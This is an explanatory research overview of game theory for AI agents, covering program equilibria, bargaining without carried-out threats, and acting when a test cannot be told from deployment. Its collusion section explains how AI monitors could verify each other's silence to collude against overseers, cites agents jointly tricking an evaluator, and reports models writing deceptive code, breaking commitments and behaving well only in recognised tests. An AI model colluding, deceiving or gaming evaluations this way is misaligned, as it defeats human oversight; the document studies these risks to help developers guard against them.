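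A usable condition for trusting a more capable agent would depend only on things that developers can measure or control, such as the agent's record on similar decisions, the actions open to it and how hard it searches among them. Developers could then decide which updates an AI system may approve on its own and which need a person's approval. They could also work out how much more evidence of good values they need before giving a system access to, say, the controls of a power grid.

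## What happens when agents can read each other's code?

Game theorists use program games to study agents that can read each other's code. Each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action, and each program reads the other's source code before outputting an action in an ordinary game. Two programs form a program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz defined in 2004, if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same. The examples below use a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the earlier payoffs: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator.

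### Cooperating only with exact copies

The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, compares the other program's code with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. A player who switched to any other program would get at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium. In the ordinary game, one player can switch to defection while the other still cooperates, but here that switch requires different code, which makes the other player's CliqueBot defect too.

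CliqueBot is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that CliqueBot will defect against a copy of itself that differs only by a comment, which has no effect on what the program does. Two groups of programmers who had the same idea independently would therefore write programs that defect against each other. Adding a list of approved programs would help only with those that somebody had thought of in advance.

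### Cooperation by proof

A sturdier program would respond to what the other program does, however it is written. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, analyse FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It is not obvious what two FairBots will do, since each needs a proof about the other. Löb's theorem, which stops an agent from approving its successor, here leads to cooperation:

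1. Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If P is provable, each FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, so P is true. The axioms of arithmetic are enough to verify this from the two programs' code.
3. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It cooperates with FairBots written in other programming languages, and with some that use different axioms.

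FairBot's main weakness is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, earning 3 when it could have earned 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw, and compare it to infecting your friends with a cold to repay the virus for not making you sicker. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. It exploits unconditional cooperators but cooperates with FairBot and with itself. However, no program does best against every opponent, because somebody can always write an opponent that defects against that program and cooperates with all others.

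FairBot searches for proofs of any length. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study programs that consider only proofs of up to k characters. One is DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which is FairBot with this limit. Another is CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). If k is large enough, two DUPOCs cooperate and two CUPODs defect, so CUPOD does worse against its own copy even though it seems more trusting. Each program searches for a proof of a statement that would come true if the proof were found, and for CUPOD that statement is that both copies defect. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and staff what DUPOC does against itself, around 95% wrongly guessed that the search would fail and it would defect.

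### Cooperation by simulation

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about a large neural network's output. It is easier for an agent to run the other agent's program and see what it does, but if both try this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 solution is a program that cooperates outright with a small probability e. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the other program's move. When two such programs meet, each simulation has a chance e of ending the chain. With e = 0.1, the chain is ten runs long on average. It always ends with a program cooperating, and each earlier program copies that move, so both players cooperate.

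A program that always defects against Oesterheld's program gets 5 with probability e and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4e. This is 1.4 if e = 0.1, and it is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation whenever e is below 0.5. Occasional defection is harder to deter. If the other program cooperates with probability q, choosing independently each time it runs, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability r = e + (1 − e)q, and the other program earns 1 + 4r − q − qr on average. At e = 0.4, a program that defects one time in five earns about 3.02, slightly more than it would by always cooperating. By this formula, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if e is at most 1/3.

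The method also has trouble with three or more players. A program that simulates two others starts 2 − 2e new simulations on average, and each of those does the same, so the number can grow without limit if e is below 0.5. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving the programs a sequence of random numbers that determines how many levels of simulation to run. Each level passes a shorter sequence of these numbers to the next.

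### Which outcomes can programs sustain?

Tennenholtz proved a result known as a folk theorem, which describes every payoff that players can get in some program equilibrium. The players must be able to produce the payoffs by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random. Each player must also get at least its minimax payoff, the most it can be sure of when the others try to minimize its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 1, because a player can always defect.

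The theorem allows many equilibria besides mutual cooperation. Mutual defection is still one. In another, Ann always cooperates and Bob cooperates half the time, which gives Ann 1.5 and Bob 4 on average. Each submits a program that plays its part if the other's code is exactly as expected and defects otherwise. Ann would get at most 1 by changing her program, so she keeps it. Reading each other's code makes cooperation possible, but it does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach or who will get the larger share.

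Tennenholtz's proof relies on exact comparison of code, so these equilibria are as fragile as CliqueBot's. Cooper and colleagues asked how many of these equilibria programs can reproduce by simulating each other. If the programs share a source of random numbers, simulation can sustain any achievable payoffs that give every player strictly more than its minimax payoff. Without a shared source, simulation cannot sustain all of them, and Cooper and colleagues left open exactly which ones it can.

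### Progress on the 2022 problems

Critch and colleagues listed ten open problems, several of which are about what two short programs do when they play each other. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues solved two of these for a specific proof system and made progress on two more in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (November 2026). They checked their results in the proof assistant Lean, using about 159,000 lines of code, most of it written by AI agents.

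One problem that has been solved is what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Each program becomes the other if you swap "cooperate" and "defect" throughout its code, which suggests they should take opposite actions. Critch and colleagues saw a gap in this argument, because the swap does not extend to the part of the program that checks proofs. Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by designing a proof system in which swapping the two words turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length. One program must then cooperate while the other defects. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

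The other solved problem involved DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect". Critch and colleagues had said that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough limit on proof length, it defects against everyone. If DIMCID defects, "I cooperate" is false, which makes the whole statement true, as in the five-and-ten problem. By Löb's theorem, DIMCID finds a proof of the statement and so defects. DUPOC then defects against it. This is a good argument for checking such results by computer, since experts had misjudged a program only a few lines long.

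Duclaux and colleagues also wrote a version of PrudentBot with a limit on proof length, but they could not determine whether it cooperates with itself. The answer depends on whether a program can prove, within a given length, that another proof search with the same limit will fail. The outcome when CUPOD plays a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will too" depends on the same kind of question.

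The remaining six problems ask:

- whether Löb's theorem has a more direct proof, which could suggest how two organisations might reach cooperation in the same way
- when a population that includes DUPOCs will evolve to reward cooperation that is easy to verify
- whether two DUPOCs can find their proof on an ordinary computer, and how much their code can differ
- how to keep track of proof lengths in general, and how to build this into software that predicts the outcome of a match (two problems)
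- how to write a program for a game with a third action worse than defection, so that it aims for mutual cooperation and falls back on mutual defection

Levine suggests starting on proof lengths with a small computation that finds the smallest k at which two specific programs cooperate, given a weak proof system.

### What language models do with each other's code

Language models can read and write programs, so researchers can now study program games by experiment. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models understand strategies written as code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. It scored 88.0% on versions without comments or revealing class names, and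 84.2% when meaningless strings replaced every name. This suggests it was following the logic of the programs, although some of the strategies are well known and probably appeared in its training data. The test is also fairly easy, since it has only two possible answers and the opponent never reacts.

They then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. After each ten-round game, the agents could read the opponent's last program and rewrite their own. Some had instructions to maximise their own payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. GPT-4o classified the programs:

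- The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against being exploited, and sometimes copied their opponent's strategy.
- The selfish agents mixed defences with attempts to exploit weaknesses.
- The deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation, and only they often wrote code meant to mislead a reader.

The deceptive agents did not score especially well or substantially outscore their opponents. In a simulation where more successful types became more common, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In another game, where agents collected coins on a grid, the selfish agents took over.

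These results are weaker evidence about the effect of reading code than the set-up suggests, because players in a ten-round game can also respond to what the other has already done, and the agents increasingly did this. Their programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first game and much less afterwards, as the agents settled on simple strategies that copied the other player's moves. A one-round game would be a better test of whether language models can cooperate based on code alone.

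### Parameters and plain English

Neural networks learn by gradually adjusting numbers, not by searching for proofs. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) models this by giving each player a number to choose, called its parameter. A player's chance of cooperating rises with its own parameter plus γ times the other player's, where γ measures how strongly each responds to the other. Both players start with about a 50% chance of cooperating, and each adjusts its own parameter to increase its own payoff.

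Suppose a player raises its parameter enough to make its own cooperation one percentage point more likely. This lowers its payoff by 0.015 on average, because defecting would have earned 2 more against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector. But it also makes the other player's cooperation γ percentage points more likely, which raises the first player's payoff by 0.035γ. Moving towards cooperation therefore increases a player's payoff overall if γ is above 0.015/0.035 = 3/7, or about 0.43. If γ is lower than that, both players move towards defection.

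The formula describes only the direction in which the players start to move. It also treats γ as fixed, so it doesn't allow a player to stop responding to the other. When Todorov and colleagues let neural networks learn how strongly to respond, those that started above the threshold reached cooperation, but those that started with no response did not reliably do so. Networks that can see each other's parameters may therefore still not learn to cooperate.

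Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, replaces code with plain English. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum equally or takes it all. A language model reads both players' written strategies and works out which choice the dictator's strategy implies. Glass argues that this is closer than reading code to how agents will learn about each other in practice. In a 2013 tournament where programs could read each other's code, the top three ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

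Nine strategies each played every other strategy and itself, as both dictator and recipient. The winner, Mirror, shares with those who would share with it and scored 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always taking came last with 40.4. Two other models agreed with the original judge on more than 96% of the decisions. However, Glass designed the game so that a dictator who shares gives up only about a fifth of what the recipient gains. When Mirror plays itself, its text is consistent with both sharing and taking, so the result depends on the judge, which chose sharing. FairBot's cooperation with itself, by contrast, follows from a theorem.

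### When cooperation is collusion

Two AI systems that monitor each other may be in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which "cooperate" means not reporting what the other has done wrong. They could then use any of the methods above to collude against the people relying on them. They would not need to exchange messages or trust each other if each could verify that the other would stay silent. Two copies of one model might need only to recognise each other, as CliqueBots do.

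Real systems will usually have only partial information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability for each program it might be facing. A program cooperates if the probability that it faces a program it would cooperate with is at least α, its level of caution. They measure transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes.

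With eight programs, cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. At α = 0.8, with information about how similarly two programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. At α = 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, or 0.07 if the information was about the similarity of their code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency. The thresholds depend on the choice of programs and on the outcome assumed for matches whose real outcome is unknown. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

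They also proved a more general result that could help designers. Suppose each player can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to its opponent. Then reading code makes no difference, and the outcomes of program equilibria without randomisation are exactly those of the original game. In the monitoring example, both systems would report. Developers therefore need to ensure that each system can decide to report without the other knowing in advance. This protection only covers a single encounter, because systems that meet repeatedly can punish a report afterwards.

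Agents may not need to read each other's code to collude. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on a 2026 hacking incident in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. If the agents all wanted the same result, they were not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and hiding their code from each other would not have stopped them. Limiting transparency helps only when each system would prefer to report if it could not count on the other's silence.

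### From short programs to neural networks

The largest gap in the theory is between programs a few lines long and neural networks with billions of parameters. An agent is unlikely to prove exactly what a large network will do, but it might prove that the network will probably cooperate. Critch and colleagues studied a version of DUPOC that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and then cooperates with probability q itself. When two of these programs play each other, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% for q = 0.95. But each still needs a proof about the other's probability of cooperating. Levine suggests that logical induction could supply a degree of confidence before any proof is available, but nobody has shown that agents using it this way would reliably cooperate.

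A theory of partial transparency would also have to explain which information matters. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether giving programs more information always allows at least as much cooperation as before, since the extra information may also change how the programs act. UK AISI asks what "independent" should mean when an oversight plan depends on two AI systems being independent. A definition that only required the systems to have different code would be too weak, because FairBots with different code still cooperate.

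Answers to these questions would let developers decide whether two copies of a model can safely check each other, and whether a monitor should see the other system's reasoning or only its finished work. Developers could also judge when tools that help people understand neural networks would make collusion easier, and keep those tools away from the systems under supervision. When AI agents represent different people or companies, developers may instead want the agents to be able to verify each other's promises, and could use the same threshold to work out how much the agents need to reveal.

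## How can AI agents bargain without carrying out threats?

Agents that can read each other's code can make believable threats as well as promises. If two such agents disagree about how to divide something, they may fight and end up worse off than under deals they both turned down. Being more capable doesn't necessarily prevent this, because each agent may know things the other doesn't, each may commit to a demand, and they may have different ideas of what is fair.

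Suppose Alice's AI agent and Bob's are dividing $100. Alice's agent makes a final offer, and if Bob's refuses, they fight. A fight leaves Alice with $10, and leaves Bob with $10 if he is weak or $40 if he is strong. Alice's agent thinks there is an 80% chance that Bob is weak. It could keep $60 for her, which Bob's agent would accept either way, or keep $90, which it would accept only if Bob is weak. Keeping $90 earns 0.8 × $90 + 0.2 × $10 = $74 on average, so Alice's agent takes the risk, and one time in five a fight destroys half the money. To prevent this, Bob's agent would need proof that Bob is strong, because it would say he was strong even if he were weak.

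### Commitment races

Openness solves that problem but creates another, because an agent can also prove that it won't back down. These are the payoffs in a version of Chicken from Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, with Alice's payoff first:

| | Bob swerves | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Alice dares** | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |

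If Alice's agent visibly binds itself to dare, Bob's agent has to choose between 1 and −9, so it swerves and Alice gets 5. Bob's agent has the same incentive to commit first. Suppose each agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the other has already committed without its knowledge, and expects both to swerve if neither commits. Committing has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 9 = 3.6, and waiting has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. Both therefore commit, and both get −9. With these payoffs, committing looks better to an agent whenever it thinks the chance that the other has committed is below one in six.

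The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda on such conflicts describes a scenario in which two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each could instead promise to drop its demand if the other had made an incompatible one. But the other could exploit that promise by demanding more, so each has a reason to make its commitment unconditional.

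Faster reasoning may not help either. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Wei Dai notes that the race extends into "logical time", which means roughly that an agent can gain an advantage by settling its policy before it has worked out what the other will do.

### No agreed standard of fairness

Chicken has an equilibrium in which only Alice dares, another in which only Bob dares, and a third in which each dares one time in six. Nash's definition doesn't determine which of them the players will reach. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) calls this problem of equilibrium selection "unsolved and arguably unsolvable".

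Agents that appeal to fairness can still disagree, because there are several reasonable standards of fairness. Suppose Alice and Bob are again dividing $100 and get nothing if they disagree. Alice values every dollar equally, but Bob values x dollars at √x, so $100 is worth only twice as much to him as $25. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains in utility. An equal split gives a product of 50 × √50, or about 354. The highest possible product, about 385, comes from giving Alice $66.67 and Bob $33.33. If Alice's agent demands the Nash share and Bob's demands an equal split, their demands total $116.67.

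The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for, would give Alice $61.80. Each agent can defend the rule that favours its side. Asking the agents what they expect to happen without a deal doesn't help much, because each gains by claiming it expects to win.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for safe Pareto improvements, which are changes that are certain to leave nobody worse off, however the agents would have played.

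In their example, two countries want the same desert and each sends a representative to decide whether to demand it. A country can also send an army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so by default both send armies, and if both demand the desert they go to war. The countries can instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home, and pay them as if two unarmed demands were as bad as a war:

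| | Value with armies | Value the representatives are told to use | Real value without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **Only the first country demands** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only the second country demands** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Both refrain** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, the countries now get 1 each instead of −3. In every other case, the outcome stays the same. The countries don't have to agree on who deserves the desert or predict what their representatives will do. Each country makes its new instructions conditional on the other's, because otherwise one could send an army against an unarmed neighbour. AI agents could set such conditions by using programs that check each other's code.

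The argument assumes that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if only the names of the moves differ. The second assumption is less secure, because people often settle on an outcome that stands out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest treating the context that makes an outcome stand out as information separate from the game. The assumption would then not cover games in which context matters, unless the context could be carried over along with the moves. That may be hard with language models, whose choices can change with the wording of a prompt.

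### Turning a threat onto something harmless

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a principal gives an agent so that others will threaten that goal rather than what the principal cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her running the advertisements. She can now threaten to burn the money instead.

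Suppose the market is worth $500 to each of them and the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000. Suppose also that his agent gives in 70% of the time and that Alice always carries out a threat that fails. With the original threat, Bob loses 0.7 × $500 + 0.3 × $1,000 = $650 on average, and Alice gains 0.7 × $500 − 0.3 × $100 = $320. If she threatens to burn money instead, she still gains $320 on average, but Bob loses only 0.7 × $500 = $350.

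Bob could instead commit his agent never to give in, but that would make Alice worse off, and she might try to commit to her threat first. A surrogate goal doesn't make her worse off. Bob also doesn't have to estimate how strong her position is, as he would if he offered her money to leave him alone.

#### Would Alice go along with it?

Alice has to believe that Bob's agent will respond equally to both threats. This is a serious obstacle because Bob doesn't mind if she burns her money, so he would like his agent to refuse to give in to that threat. She might be able to check how the agent would respond by inspecting it. The Center on Long-Term Risk also suggests compensating her for the risk, for example by having the agent treat a threat to burn $95 like a threat to spend $100 on advertisements. That gives her a reason to switch to threatening to burn money, which exactly equal treatment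 would not. Oesterheld and colleagues mention making the agent less likely to give in to the original threat, but this could backfire if Alice doesn't understand the surrogate goal.

Alice has no new reason to make more threats or larger demands if the agent is as likely to give in as before and a failed threat leaves her as badly off as before. But this argument fails if Bob, knowing that failed threats no longer hurt him, has his agent give in less often.

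Oesterheld has raised the deeper objection that, although a surrogate goal improves on the agent's default way of bargaining, Bob might do even better with a third strategy, such as refusing all threats. One possible answer is to adopt the surrogate goal first and leave later commitments to the agent that has it, which has something to lose if a threat is carried out.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

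Changing a delegate's goals works only if the other side can tell what those goals are. This is hard when the delegate is a neural network, and probably impossible when people make the decision in their heads. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* therefore studies promises that others can check afterwards from the players' actions, so that courts or reputation can enforce them.

One kind of safe improvement is a promise not to use certain actions. Deciding whether a game has one of this kind is NP-complete, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it. If the players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, they can instead promise to base their actions on that. This second kind of safe improvement exists whenever default play could lead to an outcome that the players could jointly improve on.

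A third kind uses a token game. The players write down moves that mean nothing in themselves, reveal them at the same time, and then take the actions they promised for that combination of moves. If the promised actions can include random choices, a computer can find a safe improvement in polynomial time whenever one exists.

In their 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld add payments between the players. Suppose that in Chicken, Bob can also concede, which gives Alice 8 and Bob 0 when he does. He would never do this by default, since swerving is always better for him. The two could agree on these rules:

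| Written moves | Default payoffs | What they do instead | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 |
| **Only Alice dares** | 5, 1 | Bob concedes and Alice pays him 3 | 5, 3 |
| **Only Bob dares** | 1, 5 | Bob concedes and Alice pays him 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | Bob concedes and Alice pays him 4 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have no reason to play differently, and neither is worse off. This works even if each player expects to win and get 5. No fixed deal could give both players 5, because they have at most 8 to share.

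However, Alice and Bob still sometimes crash. They are playing for themselves, so they would dare more often if daring became harmless. In the desert example, the representatives face the bad payoff while the countries avoid the war.

A deal with an outside investor can prevent the crash. In the original version of Chicken, the players' payoffs add up to −18 if they crash and to 6 otherwise. They could promise the investor that if both write "dare", they will swerve instead and pay the investor the difference of 24. Each still ends up with −9, but nobody crashes. An investor who expects each player to dare one time in six would pay up to 24/36, or about 0.67, for this promise, and the players share that money whatever happens. The investor must have no influence over their moves, and the players must not learn the price until afterwards.

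Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested these methods on 50,000 random games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Token games with payments offered a safe improvement in 46% of games, compared with 9% for token games without payments and 6% for changing delegates' goals. In 71% of the improvements found with payments, only one player could gain. Real conflicts may differ a lot from random games.

### When would agents agree to this?

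An improvement that leaves everybody better off may still fail if agents bargain differently because they expect it. Suppose two agents playing Chicken agree that if both dare, they will both swerve instead of crashing, for 3 each. Daring now earns 5 if the other agent swerves and 3 if it dares, while swerving earns 3 or 1, so both dare. This does no harm when they play each other, but an agent that has become used to daring will crash into a daring opponent that never joined the agreement.

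In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study programs that renegotiate. Each program bargains as it otherwise would, but if this leads to conflict with another such program, each proposes a less harmful outcome, and they accept it if their proposals match. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two agents negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. If both can renegotiate, they might agree that each will attempt a takeover without the device. In another version, they would honour the result of a simulated war.

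DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, each agent prefers to take part, and none ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. In Chicken, that would mean getting at least 1 instead of −9. The agents must choose their programs independently and be able to verify how each other's programs would have acted in other circumstances. They must also not expect agents that refuse to take part to bargain harder against agents that take part.

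These conditions are demanding. The Center on Long-Term Risk says unpublished work suggests that the core argument holds even if the agents don't choose independently, but this still needs checking. The center also wants to rework one of the published algorithms, which is open to exploitation because it offers its fallback unconditionally.

It is also unclear what an agent must promise about its demands. It might promise to demand the same amount whether or not the other side takes part. But it could keep that promise by always demanding 60%, even though it would have demanded only 50% had it known from the start that the other side would refuse. A stricter condition would rule this out, but researchers disagree about whether it is necessary.

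### Kosoy's agents that lower their demands

In Vanessa Kosoy's model of "infra-Bayesian haggling", agents gradually lower their demands and need no separate agreement. Once a group can guarantee what its members are demanding, it fixes its strategy, and the remaining agents continue haggling.

In Chicken, both agents would start by demanding 5. If they lower their demands at about the same speed, they meet at 3 each, either by both swerving or by taking turns to dare. If Alice's agent is much slower, Bob's may come down to 1 while Alice's still gets 5. An agent never ends up with less than it could have guaranteed itself, which in Chicken is the 1 it can always get by swerving.

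Kosoy described the idea as half-baked. Two agents that lower their demands at similar speeds reach an efficient outcome, but two dissimilar agents may not. With more than two agents, the outcome can be inefficient even if they are identical, because several incompatible groups could form. She also assumes that the agents already know the rules of the game.

The larger difficulty is that the slower agent gets more. Kosoy acknowledges that if agents can choose how stubborn to be, that choice is much like a game of Chicken. Her proposal therefore moves the commitment race to an earlier stage without ending it. Dai doubted that such an early approach would work.

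### Experiments with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether a model responded to both in the same way. Two methods worked much better than explaining the idea in a prompt. One was fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples. The other used three separate prompts. The model first checks for a threat to burn money, then rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and then responds to the rewritten version. The last prompt doesn't reveal that the original threat was harmless, so the model has no reason to respond to it differently.

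The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects, such as trying to stop people burning money when nobody had made a threat. Fine-tuning and simple prompting sometimes changed the models' behaviour badly in other situations. All the fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, which is much older than today's models, and the experiments did not test whether a threatener would trust the result.

Without enforcement, a language model's promise may mean little. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports how often models broke commitments they had stated, averaged over ten rounds:

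| Game | GPT | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diner's dilemma (sharing a restaurant bill)** | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| **El Farol (avoiding a crowded bar)** | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| **Tragedy of the commons (using a shared resource)** | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| **Volunteer's dilemma (one player pays for all)** | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |

No model was reliable in every game. How often a model broke its commitments could also change quickly with experience. In a public goods game, where players contribute to a shared fund, GPT broke its commitments 97% of the time in the first round and 5% in the tenth. Claude's rate fell from 100% to 8%.

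Models' demands are fairly modest when they bargain without threats. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, models playing against other models typically demanded between 32% and 51% of what was at stake. Two such demands would rarely add up to much more than the total. This is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence about agents that can make binding commitments and have something important to lose. How much a model demanded was also unrelated to how often it cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a developer can't infer one from the other.

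### What is still open

Most games with one safe improvement have many, and players may disagree about which to adopt. In Chicken with payments, for example, Alice and Bob could change the payments so that one of them gains more. Choosing an improvement is therefore a new bargaining problem, though if the players fail to agree, they only return to the original game. DiGiovanni and colleagues' renegotiation programs avoid this problem under their assumptions. A more general solution would have to work when one agent commits first and when neither can fully verify how the other would have behaved.

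UK AISI asks which equilibrium concept suits AI systems that can commit to actions in advance. Subgame perfection, a common refinement of Nash equilibrium, excludes threats that an agent would not want to carry out when the time came. This concept may be too narrow for agents that can make such commitments.

An answer would help developers decide which commitments an AI agent may make, and in what order. If surrogate goals work only when an agent adopts them before it makes other bargaining commitments, developers would need to add them early. Until then, developers could test, as the Center on Long-Term Risk plans to, whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives.

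The Center also warns that a rule against an AI system changing its own values without human approval could prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when nobody is available to approve one, and suggests an exception for that case. However, a misaligned system could exploit the exception by describing some other change to its values as a surrogate goal. Developers could avoid this by choosing any surrogate goal themselves before they deploy the agent.

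## How should an agent act when it cannot tell a test from the real thing?

Developers test an AI system before releasing it and assume that it will behave the same way afterwards. A system that recognises tests can make this assumption false by behaving well only during them. Volkswagen similarly fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. The obvious defence is to make tests look like real work. The system then meets many situations that look alike, some of them tests, and has to respond to all of them in the same way.

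Game theorists say that an agent has imperfect recall if it loses information it once had, such as whether it has been in this situation before. An AI system can be in this position even with a good memory, because developers can start many fresh copies of it, none of which knows what the others did. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) gives another example, an AI driving assistant that must judge a driver's skill but isn't allowed to store information about that person. An agent with perfect recall and no opponent never needs to choose at random, but *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) notes that one with imperfect recall may need to.

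### The absent-minded driver

The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A driver has to take the second exit off a highway to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and at the second the driver won't remember passing the first.

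Always exiting earns 0, and always continuing earns 1. If the driver continues with probability p at each junction, the trip ends at home with probability p(1 − p) and at the motel with probability p², so the plan's expected value is 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p². The maximum is 4/3, at p = 2/3.

Now the driver reaches a junction. Under this plan, every trip includes the first junction and two trips in three include the second, so there is a 60% chance that this is the first. Suppose the driver recalculates, keeping the 60% fixed and assuming that any new rule will also apply at later junctions. The expected payoff is 0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p), which is highest at p = 1/3. The driver now wants to exit twice as often as planned, despite having learned only what was certain from the start. If the driver followed the new rule on every trip, the average payoff would be only 1.

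Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) sort the proposed solutions in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to their critics. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry argued that the driver controls only the choice at the current junction and should treat the choice at the other as fixed. Exiting then earns an average of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing earns 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, because a driver who goes on to the second junction gets 2 there on average. The payoffs are equal, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. If the driver instead controls the current junction and any later one, the only rule the driver would not want to change after recalculating is to exit with probability 5/9, which is worth about 1.19 before the trip. Piccione and Rubinstein saw no compelling reason to accept only one of these views, and wrote of the paradox that "we are still confused about its resolution."

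### Sleeping Beauty

The 60% is a self-locating belief, a belief about where or when you are rather than what the world is like. Philosophers debate such beliefs using the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep and a fair coin is tossed. She wakes once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, in which case her memory of the first waking is erased before the second. "Halfers" say that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because she knew she would wake either way. "Thirders" say 1/3, because over many repetitions only a third of her wakings follow heads. The driver's 60% uses the thirders' rule.

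We can judge the rules by the choices they recommend. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer, 2017) describes a game in which Beauty bets each time she wakes. A bet on heads pays $5 if the coin landed heads, and a bet on tails pays $2 if it landed tails, or $4 over two wakings. Before going to sleep, she expects $2.50 from always betting on heads and $2 from always betting on tails. But if she is a thirder who follows evidential decision theory (EDT), she compares 1/3 × $5 = $1.67 with 2/3 × $4 = $2.67 when she wakes, and bets on tails. She has counted the extra waking twice, once in her belief about the coin and once in treating her current bet as settling both bets.

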